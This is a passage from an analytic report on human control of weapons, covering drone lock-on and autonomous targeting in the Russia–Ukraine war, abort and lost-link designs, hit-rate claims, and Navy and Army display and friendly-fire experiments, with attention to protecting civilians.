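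The contrast between Bagram and Kandahar is the closest thing in either case to a test of a context display, but it is a loose test because Kandahar also had a lawyer and officers who knew more about the night's events. Still, a line on the video reading "distance to Khod: 12.8 km, increasing" would have shown the colonel the trend he failed to work out himself, much as a climb arrow might have helped the crew of USS Vincennes. The screeners' messages could also have gone directly to the commander at Khod instead of through a crew that disagreed with them. He would have needed a device to read them, and too many messages could have distracted him in a fight.

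In Kabul, a label on the aid group's office would have provided the useful context. Such labels depend on someone keeping the list up to date and getting it to the crew. Just Security reports that a US aircrew in Afghanistan attacked a hospital in 2015, killing more than forty people, after the Air Force failed to ensure that the crew had and properly used a no-strike list that included the building.

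## Target designation and lock-on in drones used in combat

The crews over Uruzgan and Kabul had hours of video, but the pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine may lose the video feed seconds before impact. Many of these pilots fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which they steer into the target using live video from the drone's camera. Terrain or jamming can cut the radio link. Euromaidan Press's *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* reports that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach their targets.

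Lock-on is a common way to keep a drone on target if its link to the pilot fails. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and the drone's tracker, software that follows the object from one video frame to the next, steers towards it. According to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), the software stores an image of the target and can follow the target as it moves.

### From search to handoff

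According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical FPV strike involves three to six people, including someone who watches other sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. The pilot may therefore have to find, in moving and often poor video, an object that someone else has already judged to be a target. If the pilot marks a different truck in roughly the right place, the tracker will follow it just as well.

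Kyiv Independent reports that pilots using the usual Ukrainian systems can click on anything in view, such as a soldier or a bunker. Some displays also suggest targets. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025), relaying a report by the German newspaper Bild, describes strike videos from Ukraine's Azov corps in which green boxes surround potential targets. These cues may draw attention away from an unmarked person nearby, as cues did in the tank-gunner study.

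The boxes can also appear before the pilot has seen the target. A Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), includes an enthusiastic comment that the AI can put a square on a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not even see. In that case, the pilot can't check the box against the picture.

Before handing over control, the pilot needs to check that the tracker is on the chosen object and stays there as the drone moves. After handoff, the pilot watches until the picture breaks up or the drone hits. In a New York Times Magazine account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Bumblebee drone lost its link but kept heading for the warehouse in Borysivka that its pilot had chosen. A second drone filmed it exploding against an outside wall. It hit the building after manually flown drones had missed, but it was unclear whether it had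 harmed any Russian soldiers.

### What handoff fixes

When handing control to the tracker, the pilot judges that the object is the one the commander approved, that it is a lawful target, and that the presence of anyone nearby doesn't make the attack wrong. The tracker only keeps the drone pointed at something that looks like the marked object. If a civilian walks up to a marked vehicle, the vehicle looks the same, so the tracker stays locked on. If a soldier surrenders, attacking him becomes unlawful, but a tracker that follows shapes and movement won't drop the lock for that reason.

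The distance at lock-on determines how long the pilot's judgment has to remain correct and how well the pilot can see the target when making it. The table assumes a drone flying at 25 metres per second, an image 640 pixels wide that covers 30 degrees, and a truck 2.5 metres high.

| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | Height of the truck on screen | Distance a pedestrian can walk |
|---|---|---|---|
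| 500 m | 20 s | 6 pixels | 28 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 s | 3 pixels | 56 m |
| 2,000 m | 80 s | 1.5 pixels | 112 m |

These distances are realistic. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* reports that one Ukrainian system, TFL-1, guides the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the range of target recognition at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. By Johnson's figures, the pilot in this example could not reliably tell a truck from a tank at any of these distances.

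Locking on from farther away to avoid jamming generally means a worse view of the target and a longer wait before impact, though cameras differ and a reconnaissance drone may already have had a closer look. CSIS sees an advantage in leaving recognition to software, which doesn't tire and can recognize targets despite some decoys and camouflage that fool people. If CSIS is right, a pilot who approves a box around a distant object is mostly trusting the software.

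### Does lock-on keep the human choice or end it?

Supporters argue that lock-on lets a drone carry out its operator's decision despite jamming. A drone that loses its link might otherwise drift off course and come down somewhere nobody chose, but with lock-on it at least heads for an object that a person picked.

Critics answer that the pilot sees best in the last seconds, when the target fills the screen and a child beside it would be easiest to see. ISW similarly argues that FPV drone operators in general can, in theory, take more care because they see what they are about to hit.

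Both arguments are sound. Lock-on preserves the choice the pilot made earlier, but the pilot cannot revise it once the link is gone. Jamming a manually flown drone also ends the pilot's judgment, but the drone will probably miss, which may spare a civilian who has just arrived. Lock-on removes that accidental protection, which matters much more for a car in a village street than for a tank alone in a field. While the link holds, lock-on need not reduce the pilot's judgment over the strike, provided the pilot keeps watching and can still intervene.

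Having a human choose the target doesn't guarantee that the choice is lawful. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian FPV drone pilots hit clearly civilian targets so often that the practice is known as a "human safari", and that a UN inquiry found war crimes and crimes against humanity.

### When the tracker follows the wrong thing

Operators say that trackers need favourable conditions. According to Euromaidan Press, the commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit told Forbes that tests had been inconclusive and that the target had to stand out clearly from its background. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade told the outlet that the technology was "still raw" and did badly with vehicles moving over uneven ground.

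CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the basic version of the tracker on Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, relies on contrast and movement and doesn't classify the object it follows. If another truck passes in front of the one being followed, such a tracker could plausibly switch to it. The pilot would see a box around a truck both before and after the switch. Neither side appears to have published how often this happens.

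Four display requirements follow from these problems.

**The mark on a locked object should be unmistakable.** It should differ from the boxes around suggested targets and change when the drone starts to steer itself. Breaking Defense reports that videos from Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, once showed a moving box and the words "target locked", but viewers couldn't tell whether the box guided the weapon or only highlighted the target. A pilot with the same doubt would be experiencing mode confusion. Showing a small still picture of the object as the pilot marked it, beside the live view, would make it easier to notice if the lock moved to a different object.

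The display should show the operator how well the system is tracking the target. An image-match score alone could mislead, because an identical truck would match perfectly, so the display should also warn of lookalikes, for example with "2 similar objects nearby".

If the tracker loses the target and finds a similar object, the pilot should have to make a new decision and mark the target again. If this check is too sensitive, every brief obstruction, such as smoke, would interrupt the attack, and pilots would soon confirm out of habit. Once the link fails, the pilot can't respond, so the designer has to decide how the drone should treat the lack of a response. Treating it as a refusal would preserve the human choice, though some targets would be missed.

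Before handoff, the screen should show what the weapon will do if the link fails, with a message such as "link lost: continues to marked object" or "link lost: breaks off". If the weapon has a working abort, the pilot should ideally be able to choose between the two for each target. The 2012 US directive had a rule on lost communications, but it did not require the screen to show the operator what the weapon would do.

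### Practice in Ukraine and Russia

In August 2026, machine vision was still used at scale only to lock on to targets that a human had chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that Ukraine has introduced dozens of such systems, some in thousands of drones, and has said that a human must decide whether to strike. Ukraine may be relaxing this position. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces in Crimea are testing systems that select targets independently.

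CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic lock-on. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. One Lancet operator described an aid, switched on in the final approach, that "takes over and does the job". However, Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attack on a sea drone thought a person had steered the Lancet to the end. Smooth footage of a hit is therefore poor evidence of what the software did.

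### What the hit rates count

Developers of Ukrainian AI drones claim that 80% hit their targets, but the National Guard commander disputed that the drones outperform a skilled pilot. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that the hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with a module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. That figure comes from one brigade's preliminary data, so its reliability depends on the number of flights. With ten flights without the module and ten with it, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 3% to 56% and 44% to 97%, respectively.

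DroneXL (2026), citing the New York Times, also gives a rate of over 70% for drones from former Google head Eric Schmidt's ventures. CSIS estimates that strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed with autonomous navigation. That estimate covers more than lock-on because autonomous navigation also helps drones reach the target area.

Hit rates can depend heavily on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 50 to jamming before any lock, and hits with 40 of the rest. Its hit rate is 80% of the drones that got close enough to lock on, but 40% of those launched. Both figures are accurate, but a manufacturer has a reason to prefer the higher one.

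Observation supports the more modest claim that lock-on makes some otherwise impossible strikes possible. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) said his unit "simply could not hit" one target 20 kilometres away without lock-on. Reuters describes the target as "what appeared to be" a Russian tank. The strike would count as a success in a hit rate even if the target was something else, because a hit rate measures only whether the drone hit the marked object.

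### Drones reported to choose their own targets

Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia's V2U attack drone can search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The agency found that an operator could also fly it by video over a mobile network, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*.

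The best-known incident took place in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in its market. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* attributes this account to the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as "Flash". CSIS treats the attack as autonomous target selection by a group that had left its planned route. But CSIS also reports that V2Us intercepted that June and July still had modems, so an operator could have taken part in the May attack.

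The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 are stronger evidence, because they had no modem or other outside communication system, so nobody could have steered them during the attack. That alone doesn't establish that the software chose a target, since a drone can also fly to a preprogrammed location. Calibre Defence adds that it was unclear what Russia had trained the V2U to attack, and that software would struggle to tell whether an ordinary car was in military or civilian use, because both armies drive them.

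CSIS's publications differ on whether Russia has fielded a fully autonomous system. The report on Russia concludes that it "likely" has. *Defining Autonomy* first states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, then that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. This is partly because *Defining Autonomy* counts planning a route and choosing how to strike as part of "end-to-end" autonomy, while the US directive's definition requires neither. A V2U that picked one car out of several would count as autonomous under the directive even if it flew a programmed route.

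More detailed evidence comes from a later attack, on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza reports that it flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and other attacks and found cameras and small AI computers but no control antennas. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drones were trained to recognise, such as propane tanks.

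The investigators belong to one side in the war, and the journalists saw the remains of two other drones, not the one that killed the three people. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the computer chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, while their maker, Nvidia, said they have many uses. The reports are also not all independent of each other. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, was also the source for the account of an earlier Molniya without a control antenna in InternetUA's *"Це поганий знак"* (2026).

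Together, this is strong evidence that Russia attacks with drones that no operator controls at the end of the flight, and fairly good evidence that software picks the final object. Little is known about how well the software distinguishes targets. At Zaporizhzhia, the investigators believe that a person programmed the petrol station as the destination and the drone looked for a tank there. If so, a human chose the target and the drone chose where to hit it, which is a more limited decision than picking out cars in a market.

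If operators can't watch video from a drone during its attack, they can exercise judgment only when they program it on the planning screen. That screen would need to show the area the drone may search, how long it may search, and everything in recent images of that area that the software would accept as a target. It could not show who would be there when the drone arrived, such as someone filling up a car.

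## Abort, wave-off and recall in fielded weapons

If a driver pulls into a petrol station that an attack drone is already approaching, only an abort command can help. The drone wreckage Ukrainian investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia attack had no antenna to receive such a command. Many other weapons accept abort commands, but what they do next varies.

| What the crew does | What it needs | Main problem |
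|---|---|---|
| Holds fire before release | A current picture and contact with whoever is about to fire | Someone may still arrive after release |
| Diverts the weapon in flight | A link, time to turn, and an empty place within reach | The weapon still explodes somewhere |
| Waves it off for another pass | A link, time, and enough fuel or battery to circle | It may have energy for only one attempt |
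| Recalls it to land | A link or a preset route, energy for the trip, and a landing site | It brings a warhead back to friendly troops |
| Destroys it in flight | A link, and nobody nearby or underneath | Fragments fall on whatever is below |

Every abort option in the table also depends on somebody seeing a reason to stop. Holding fire is not strictly an abort, although soldiers often call it one. The Algemeiner's *IDF Releases Video Showing Pilot Aborting Air Strike After Spotting Children* (2021) describes an Israeli pilot who reported people, possibly children, near a target, and an operator who replied that they would not strike it.

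Diverting a weapon is sometimes the only option left after launch. In Ynet's *IDF releases footage*, the Israeli military says it steered a munition away from a gathering of civilians in Gaza because it could not cancel the strike once the munition was launched. A crew can divert a weapon only as far as its remaining flight allows. A bomb falling at 200 metres per second, 10 seconds from the ground, has at most two kilometres of flight left and uses part of that to turn. If the nearest empty field is three kilometres away, the crew would have to divert the bomb earlier to reach it.

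Few small attack drones can land. One exception is Israel's Orbiter 1K, which can reportedly return to base for reuse if it finds no target. The American Switchblade, which troops launch from a tube, can't be recovered. Its operator can wave it off or, as C4ISRNET's *First, don't call them "kamikaze drones"* (2015) explains, detonate the warhead in flight.

### The last useful abort point

In a hypothetical example, a weapon is flying at 50 metres per second towards a parked truck when a child steps out from behind it. The video reaches the operator 0.5 seconds late, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the weapon takes 1 second to turn away. The total is 3.5 seconds, so the operator can abort in time only if the weapon is at least 3.5 × 50 = 175 metres away when the child appears.

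| Event | Time | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| The child steps out | 0 s | 175 m |
| The operator's screen shows the child | 0.5 s | 150 m |
| The operator presses abort | 2.0 s | 75 m |
| The weapon receives the command | 2.5 s | 50 m |
| The weapon has turned away | 3.5 s | 0 m |

This figure is a minimum, because the weapon also has to miss by more than the reach of its warhead. The assumed reaction time is also optimistic, and an operator who takes five seconds, perhaps to ask a colleague, needs 350 metres.

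The picture may not be good enough at that distance. The camera in the earlier lock-on example has 640 pixels across a 30-degree view, so a person half a metre wide covers about three pixels at 175 metres. By Johnson's figures, an observer could detect that something was there but would need about eight pixels to recognise it as a person. A person covers eight pixels at 75 metres, 1.5 seconds before impact. With a 10-degree view, a person would cover about ten pixels at 175 metres, but the camera would show only a 31-metre width of ground, so the operator would be less likely to see somebody approaching from the side.

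The screen should therefore count down to the last useful abort, not to impact, because an operator watching the time to impact will think there are 3.5 more seconds to abort than there are. The abort control should also work with a single action. A confirmation step makes sense before releasing a weapon, but when aborting, an extra second uses up another 50 metres, and an accidental abort usually wastes only a weapon or a pass.

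### Manufacturers' statements and test records

According to the reference page *AeroVironment Switchblade*, the operator of the small Switchblade can cancel an attack until a few seconds before impact. A commonly quoted limit is four seconds. At its top speed of about 160 kilometres per hour, the drone travels 178 metres in that time, very close to the hypothetical result.

Claims about newer weapons are less precise. Seapower's *AeroVironment Unveils Improved Version of Switchblade One-Way Attack Drone* describes a wave-off on the larger Switchblade 600 that works "at any time" and lets the operator attack the same target again or choose another. No wave-off can work at literally any time, because the command takes time to arrive and the weapon needs room to turn.

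The U.S. Army's *Potent anti-armor munition integrated into MQ-9 at Yuma Proving Ground* describes a trial in which a Switchblade 600 circled the target so that the operator could confirm it, then began a high-speed attack. An abort would have been easiest while it circled. In the final dash, which the drone makes at about 51 metres per second, the 175-metre calculation applies almost exactly. That calculation may even be too optimistic, since the operator's commands travelled by satellite and the video came through a relay on another drone.

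The evidence for Israel's Harop, a larger loitering munition, comes mainly from its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). IAI's *MSL HAROP Brochure* (2025) states that a remote human supervises the weapon and that it "may be aborted if required". The brochure also claims immunity to jamming of satellite navigation, but that claim does not cover the link that carries an abort command, so a Harop that can still navigate accurately may be unable to receive the command.

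IAI's older Harpy looks for radars that are transmitting and is generally described as a fire-and-forget weapon. Its user exercises judgment by choosing when and where to launch it. A communications link alone would give the user little reason to stop an attack, because a radar signal wouldn't show that a family was living beside the radar. Janes reports that the newer Mini Harpy combines Harpy's ability to lock on to radars with Harop's human-controlled camera guidance. IAI states that its operators can stop an attack "at any stage", but this claim is subject to the same physical limit as the Switchblade claim.

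The Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, has the best public test record. It can fly about 1,850 kilometres, so a crew may have an hour or more to reconsider after launch. From the Block IV version onwards, controllers can redirect it to a planned alternative target or a new one. The missile sends back its condition and limited imagery, so controllers will often have to rely on other sources for a reason to divert it.

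FlightGlobal reports that the missile's two-way link worked only half the time in one early cycle of developmental testing. A Navy official blamed the missile's slow modem and the military's system for allotting satellite time, in which a separate controller assigns each transmission and enforces a time limit. An abort command could therefore have to wait for a slot while the missile kept flying.

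Training was also a problem. According to *Tactical Tomahawk Missile*, a fiscal 2003 report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), crews could practise only with simulations on their own ship's computers, rather than exchange live messages with other ships, shore stations and simulated missiles. The office also rejected as inadequate a test plan with one real missile and three simulators.

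DOT&E's *Tactical Tomahawk Weapon System (TTWS)*, the report for the following year, found the new missile effective if crews used it like the old one. DOT&E advised against using commands after launch until the Navy had fixed the deficiencies and tested the repairs. This is probably the clearest public case of a weapon whose control for changing an attack in flight was not yet reliable. Only tests with crews and a realistic network were likely to expose the problem.

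DOT&E describes a 2008 test of the Navy's corrections to earlier deficiencies. Defense Media Network's *Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Network-enabled Tomahawk*, which relays a manufacturer's press release, describes a missile that photographed a simulated strike, circled, and accepted a new target from controllers in Bahrain. In 2013 DOT&E ended its oversight after nine years of satisfactory performance. That judgment covered the reliability and performance of the whole weapon system, so it does not measure how often a command to divert succeeds. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E did not yet have enough data to judge the effectiveness of a later set of upgrades.

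### What the weapon does when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses its link, and there are military and humanitarian arguments for each default.

| Default | Military case | Humanitarian case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Jamming doesn't save the target | The weapon goes to a place that somebody checked | Nobody can stop it if the scene changes |
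| Loiter | The attack can resume when the link returns | Nothing explodes while nobody is watching | Fuel or battery runs out |
| Return | The force keeps an expensive weapon | The warhead leaves the area | It may endanger its own side or reveal the launch site |
| Self-destruct | The enemy can't capture the weapon | It leaves no intact warhead for civilians to find | Someone may be underneath |

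Loitering after a lost link has worked in at least one exercise. AFCEA's *Novel System Expected To Enhance Long-Range Fires Space* reports that Switchblade 600 operators at the US Army's National Training Center sometimes lost contact with the drone because so many radios and drones were using the same frequencies. The drone circled until they regained contact, and then they continued the mission. This happened without any enemy jamming, so designers should treat link loss as a normal event. But the drone can fly for at most 45 minutes, so it needs a second default in case the link is still down when the battery runs low.

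The enemy can also influence which default takes effect by jamming the link. If the weapon breaks off when it loses contact, a cheap jammer protects a tank as effectively as a school. If the weapon continues, as it usually does after a lock-on handoff, jamming removes the attacker's last chance to spare a civilian.

A single default action for the whole flight seems inadequate. Loitering has few drawbacks before the operator has committed to a target. After that, the best default depends on the target, as it does with lock-on. Before launch, the crew could choose a default for each target and mark an empty area where the weapon could be diverted. The screen would then need to show whether the weapon could still reach that area.

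### Aborts in combat

The most quoted account of aborts in the field concerns the Switchblade in Afghanistan. A US Army official told C4ISRNET that its wave-off feature had prevented civilian casualties "on more than a dozen occasions". He declined to say how the Army had used the weapon or how many it had sent, so a rate can't be calculated from that count. Even if crews had attempted exactly 12 wave-offs and all had worked, this would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 78%.

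The official was also comparing the Switchblade with mortars and other weapons that nobody controls in flight. He said the Switchblade let troops use firepower where the risk to nearby civilians would otherwise have ruled it out. This complicates the humanitarian argument, because if the abort persuades commanders to attack where they would have held fire, civilians benefit only if the abort works often enough to make up for the additional attacks.

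Israel has published several cases of diversion. Israel Hayom's *Israel did everything possible to avoid civilian casualties in Gaza* (2021) reports that the military diverted five of its most valuable missiles after firing them, when it learned that combatants might not be at the target. These examples, like the one in Ynet's account, come from the attacker. They are reasonable evidence that diversion is possible, but a military has little reason to release footage of a diversion that came too late.

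An air-defence case is more convincing because it began with an embarrassing error. Shoval (2021), in *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict*, reports that in May 2021 Israel's rocket-defence system mistook an Israeli fighter for a target. Its crew noticed seconds before impact and ordered the interceptor to self-destruct. In the 2003 F/A-18 accident, by contrast, nobody aborted the Patriot interceptor, although an Army board concluded that someone could have. The published accounts still do not make clear whether USS Gettysburg could have stopped its missiles.

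Drone strikes sometimes allow more time. Popular Science's *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet's mettle* describes US strikes in which missiles arrived 20 to 30 seconds after launch while other drones watched for people approaching. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, a crew able to steer the missile away could use roughly the first 16 to 26 seconds. A watcher with a wide view might well spot a pedestrian 30 metres away in that time, but the crew could not divert the missile to save someone who stepped out of a doorway in the last three seconds.

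### Measuring whether an abort gives control

Public evidence indicates that operators can stop some weapons after launch and have occasionally saved lives by doing so, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that an abort button keeps an attack under human control until impact. Puscas writes that an interface is an effective means of control only if it is highly usable and its operators are adequately trained. Testing the button alone would not assess the interface's usability or the operators' training.

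A demonstration could overstate how often an abort function prevents harm, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a reason to stop arises after launch in 100 attacks. In 60 of them it arises before the last useful abort point, and operators notice it in 70% of those. The command gets through 90% of the time, and the weapon then reaches a safe place 95% of the time. The abort prevents harm in 60 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 36 attacks. A demonstration in which the operator knows when to press the button would measure only the last two steps, giving a success rate of about 86%. If the link worked only half the time, as Tomahawk's once did, the abort would prevent harm in about 20 attacks instead of 36.

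A useful trial would put a civilian into the scene at an unannounced moment in only some attacks, with the delays and jamming the crew would face in war. The testers would record when the civilian became visible, when the operator reacted, when the weapon received the command and where it ended up. They would also count attacks that operators broke off for no good reason, because otherwise a crew that aborted every attack would get a perfect score.

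Combat records could supply the missing total. For each launch, a military would need to log whether a reason to stop appeared, whether anyone tried to stop the weapon, and what happened next. Reviewers would have to check the video from every strike, including those that drew no complaint, because an operator who never noticed a civilian would not have logged an abort.

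## Simulator, exercise and operational tests under stress

A trial of an abort control can include jamming, delay and an unexpected civilian. The prospect of someone dying is harder to reproduce than other pressures of combat, because the operator knows that nobody will die in the trial.

| Pressure | How a test can create it | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Many tracks at once | Little |
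| Lack of time | Threats at realistic speeds | Little |
| Conflicting information | Scripted faults and doubtful tracks | Faults that nobody thought to script |
| Tiredness | Night shifts, long tasks, lost sleep | Months of deployment |
| Boredom | Hours of quiet watch | A crew in a test expects something to happen |
| Fear | Noise, smoke, confusion | A real chance of being killed |
| Responsibility | Observers and grades | The knowledge that a mistake will kill someone |

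Tests can reproduce even severe tiredness. *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance, cognition*, for example, tested people during a military exercise with acute sleep deprivation. Fear of death is the main stress that tests don't reproduce. This matters more for a panel of evidence, which helps only if somebody is calm enough to read it, than for an interlock, which blocks a launch whether or not the crew is frightened.

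### What the TADMUS display showed

The US Navy's largest attempt to test displays under pressure was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme it began after the Vincennes shootdown. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes baseline tests in which existing consoles gave even experienced officers poor support. The officers made much the same mistakes as the Vincennes crew: they confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and sometimes kept their first view of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

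The prototype display was for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who decide together whether to fire. Its designers chose not to automate that decision. They rearranged data the ship already had and showed most of it as pictures instead of numbers. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, along with the range of its weapons and the ship's. A second showed the planned responses on a distance scale, so the officers could see which were due and which they had carried out.

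A third panel, called "basis for assessment", is the most relevant to mistaken identity. It listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, the officer might have to assume it was carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look at it.

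Eight expert teams tried the display in a simulator. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the display beside its usual consoles and two with the usual consoles alone. The scenarios presented many tracks in a short time, and a significant number were ambiguous.

| Measure | Result with the display |
|---|---|
| Naming the most important tracks, compared with the choices of five outside experts | Significantly better early and midway, no different late |
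| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more likely |
| Warning aircraft or illuminating them with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of basic sensor data | Fewer |

The evidence is good for a small experiment, because each team served as its own comparison. The teams also knew their usual consoles far better than the new display, which probably put the new display at a disadvantage.

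Morrison and colleagues do not report how often the teams attacked friendly or civilian aircraft. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such attacks, but their ratings are much weaker evidence than a count. The teams may also have taken more defensive action partly because they were readier to act, although the unchanged number of warnings suggests that they did not become more aggressive in general. The officers found the panel most helpful when data conflicted and they had time to read it, so a crew with ten seconds might never look at it.

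### Separating the display from the training

TADMUS also produced training in decision-making and teamwork. Johnston, Paris and Smith explain in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that earlier experiments had tested the display and the training separately, and that the last experiment would test them together.

*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports that final experiment, which involved 96 naval officers in 16 teams of six. In eight teams, everyone received the training, and the captain and tactical action officer also had the display. The other eight teams had neither. The trained teams exchanged information and communicated better, but the experimenters could not assign teams at random, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of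 the display. Separating them would require two more groups, one with only the display and one with only the training. Five teams had used the display alone in a pilot, mainly to help the researchers refine their procedure. The training also used the display, to replay scenarios afterwards.

One result does give a hint. The experimenters combined performance and workload into an efficiency score:

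E = (z_performance − z_workload) ÷ √2

Each z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average, so a positive E means a team did well relative to the effort its members reported. The two commanders averaged +0.20 in the equipped teams and −0.32 in the others. Their four teammates, who never had the display, averaged −0.05 in the equipped teams and +0.08 in the others.

All six members of a team share one performance score, so any gap between commanders and teammates must come from workload. Working backwards through the formula puts commanders' workload ratings about 0.35 standard deviations below their teammates' with the display and about 0.56 above without it. Since the whole team had the training, the display is the likelier reason for the difference, unless the training helped commanders more. This supports the view that the display made the commanders' job easier, but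 it doesn't show that they judged aircraft more accurately.

The equipped teams' advantage was largest for actions that were correct but late. Johnston and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more deliberate decision-making. That may be an improvement when a ship has several minutes to spare, but a correct launch does not help if the missile has already arrived.

### A list that changes the orders

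A related experiment, reported in St. John's *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision* (1998), isolated one part of the display, the list of possible responses. Sixteen Navy officers viewed eight printed snapshots of air-defence situations for up to 15 seconds each. One version of the list included every response from monitoring to engagement. Another was tailored to the aircraft, so if the aircraft was probably commercial, the list contained only the five mildest actions. A third showed the full list and coloured the actions that suited the aircraft.

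The officers could order any action, listed or not, but they gave milder orders for commercial aircraft when they saw the short list. The list influenced the eight most experienced officers as much as the rest. The officers remembered having seen the same snapshots under the other versions. Their threat ratings for each aircraft did not change, so the list evidently affected which actions they considered but not what they thought the aircraft was.

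Colouring the suitable actions had no such effect, so leaving an action off the list matters more than advising against it. A console could use this by leaving "engage" off the first list for any track with doubtful identification. This is risky because the software has to classify the aircraft before it can shorten the list, and an airliner wrongly classed as an enemy would get a list without the mild options. Leaving out the mild options made no significant difference to orders in this experiment, but St. John had found an effect for both kinds of aircraft in an earlier one.

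The officers were looking at paper, not fighting a battle. The study did not test whether a frightened crew would rely more heavily on the list, but this seems likely, since reading a list takes less effort than recalling one.

### Failures to withhold fire

Soldiers sometimes shoot someone they have recognised as friendly, because the finger moves before they can stop it. Psychologists study this with the Sustained Attention to Response Task. People press a key for every digit except 3, and pressing becomes automatic because most digits require it.

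Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, moved the task into a real building. Students with infrared guns cleared rooms where research assistants played friends and enemies. Only the enemies wore hats.

| Share of people who were enemies | Friends shot |
|---|---|
| 11% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 89% | 23.5% |

The 23.5% is very rough because only seven students' results counted, and each met about four friends in the last condition. In a second experiment, with 13 people, friendly fire was also more frequent when enemies were common, and the people who fired faster on enemies shot more friends. *Developing scenarios that evoke shoot/don't shoot errors* (2021), an analysis of simulated shooting scenarios for military training, also found that the ratio of hostile to non-hostile people helped predict unintended casualties.

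Mental fatigue makes the problem worse. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017), 20 infantry soldiers fired live rounds at targets that popped up for 0.6 seconds. They were supposed to shoot 80% of the targets and spare the rest, which were marked by the position of a white line. Before shooting, they spent 49 minutes either doing the digit task or watching a documentary about trains. They made wrong decisions 48% of the time after the digit task and 32% after the documentary. Their aim was no worse after the digit task, so a range test that scored only hits would not have detected the effect of fatigue.

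The evidence on overload is less consistent. *Real life does not always get in the way* (Edgar, 2020) contrasts two studies. In one, a mental load led people to shoot fewer critical targets but did not lead them to shoot more friendly ones. In the other, a memory task increased failures to hold back.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think people respond without taking in what they saw. *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely* (Bedi, Russell and Helton, 2024) argues against that explanation. The main alternative is that people are too ready to respond. A designer needs to know which is right, because a clearer friend symbol would help only an operator who hadn't noticed it. A trigger that needs two different movements might work better for an operator who noticed the symbol and fired anyway.

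None of these experiments compared triggers, sights or displays, so they don't show which design prevents the error. Bryant and Smith varied the aid in their checkpoint game, but not how tired or frightened the players were. The obvious next experiment would give tired soldiers either a one-step or a two-step trigger and count the friends they shot and the enemies they missed.

The results transfer better to rifles than to missile consoles. *Examining cognition in action* reports that soldiers' scores on laboratory attention tasks predict how they perform in augmented-reality combat drills. But a missile launch usually takes several deliberate steps, and more self-control would not have corrected the mistake made by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 or the crew of USS Gettysburg in 2024. Both crews believed they were firing at missiles.

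### Patriot crews after 2003

The US Army had a chance to test its remedies for the Patriot shootdowns in a trial of a new software version, PDB-6. The trial also included a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, modelled loosely on the combat centre of an Aegis ship. The new post was meant to move the firing decision from two people in a van to a larger team with a better view of the situation. The Army still had to find out whether that team would decide more accurately, and whether it could do so in time.

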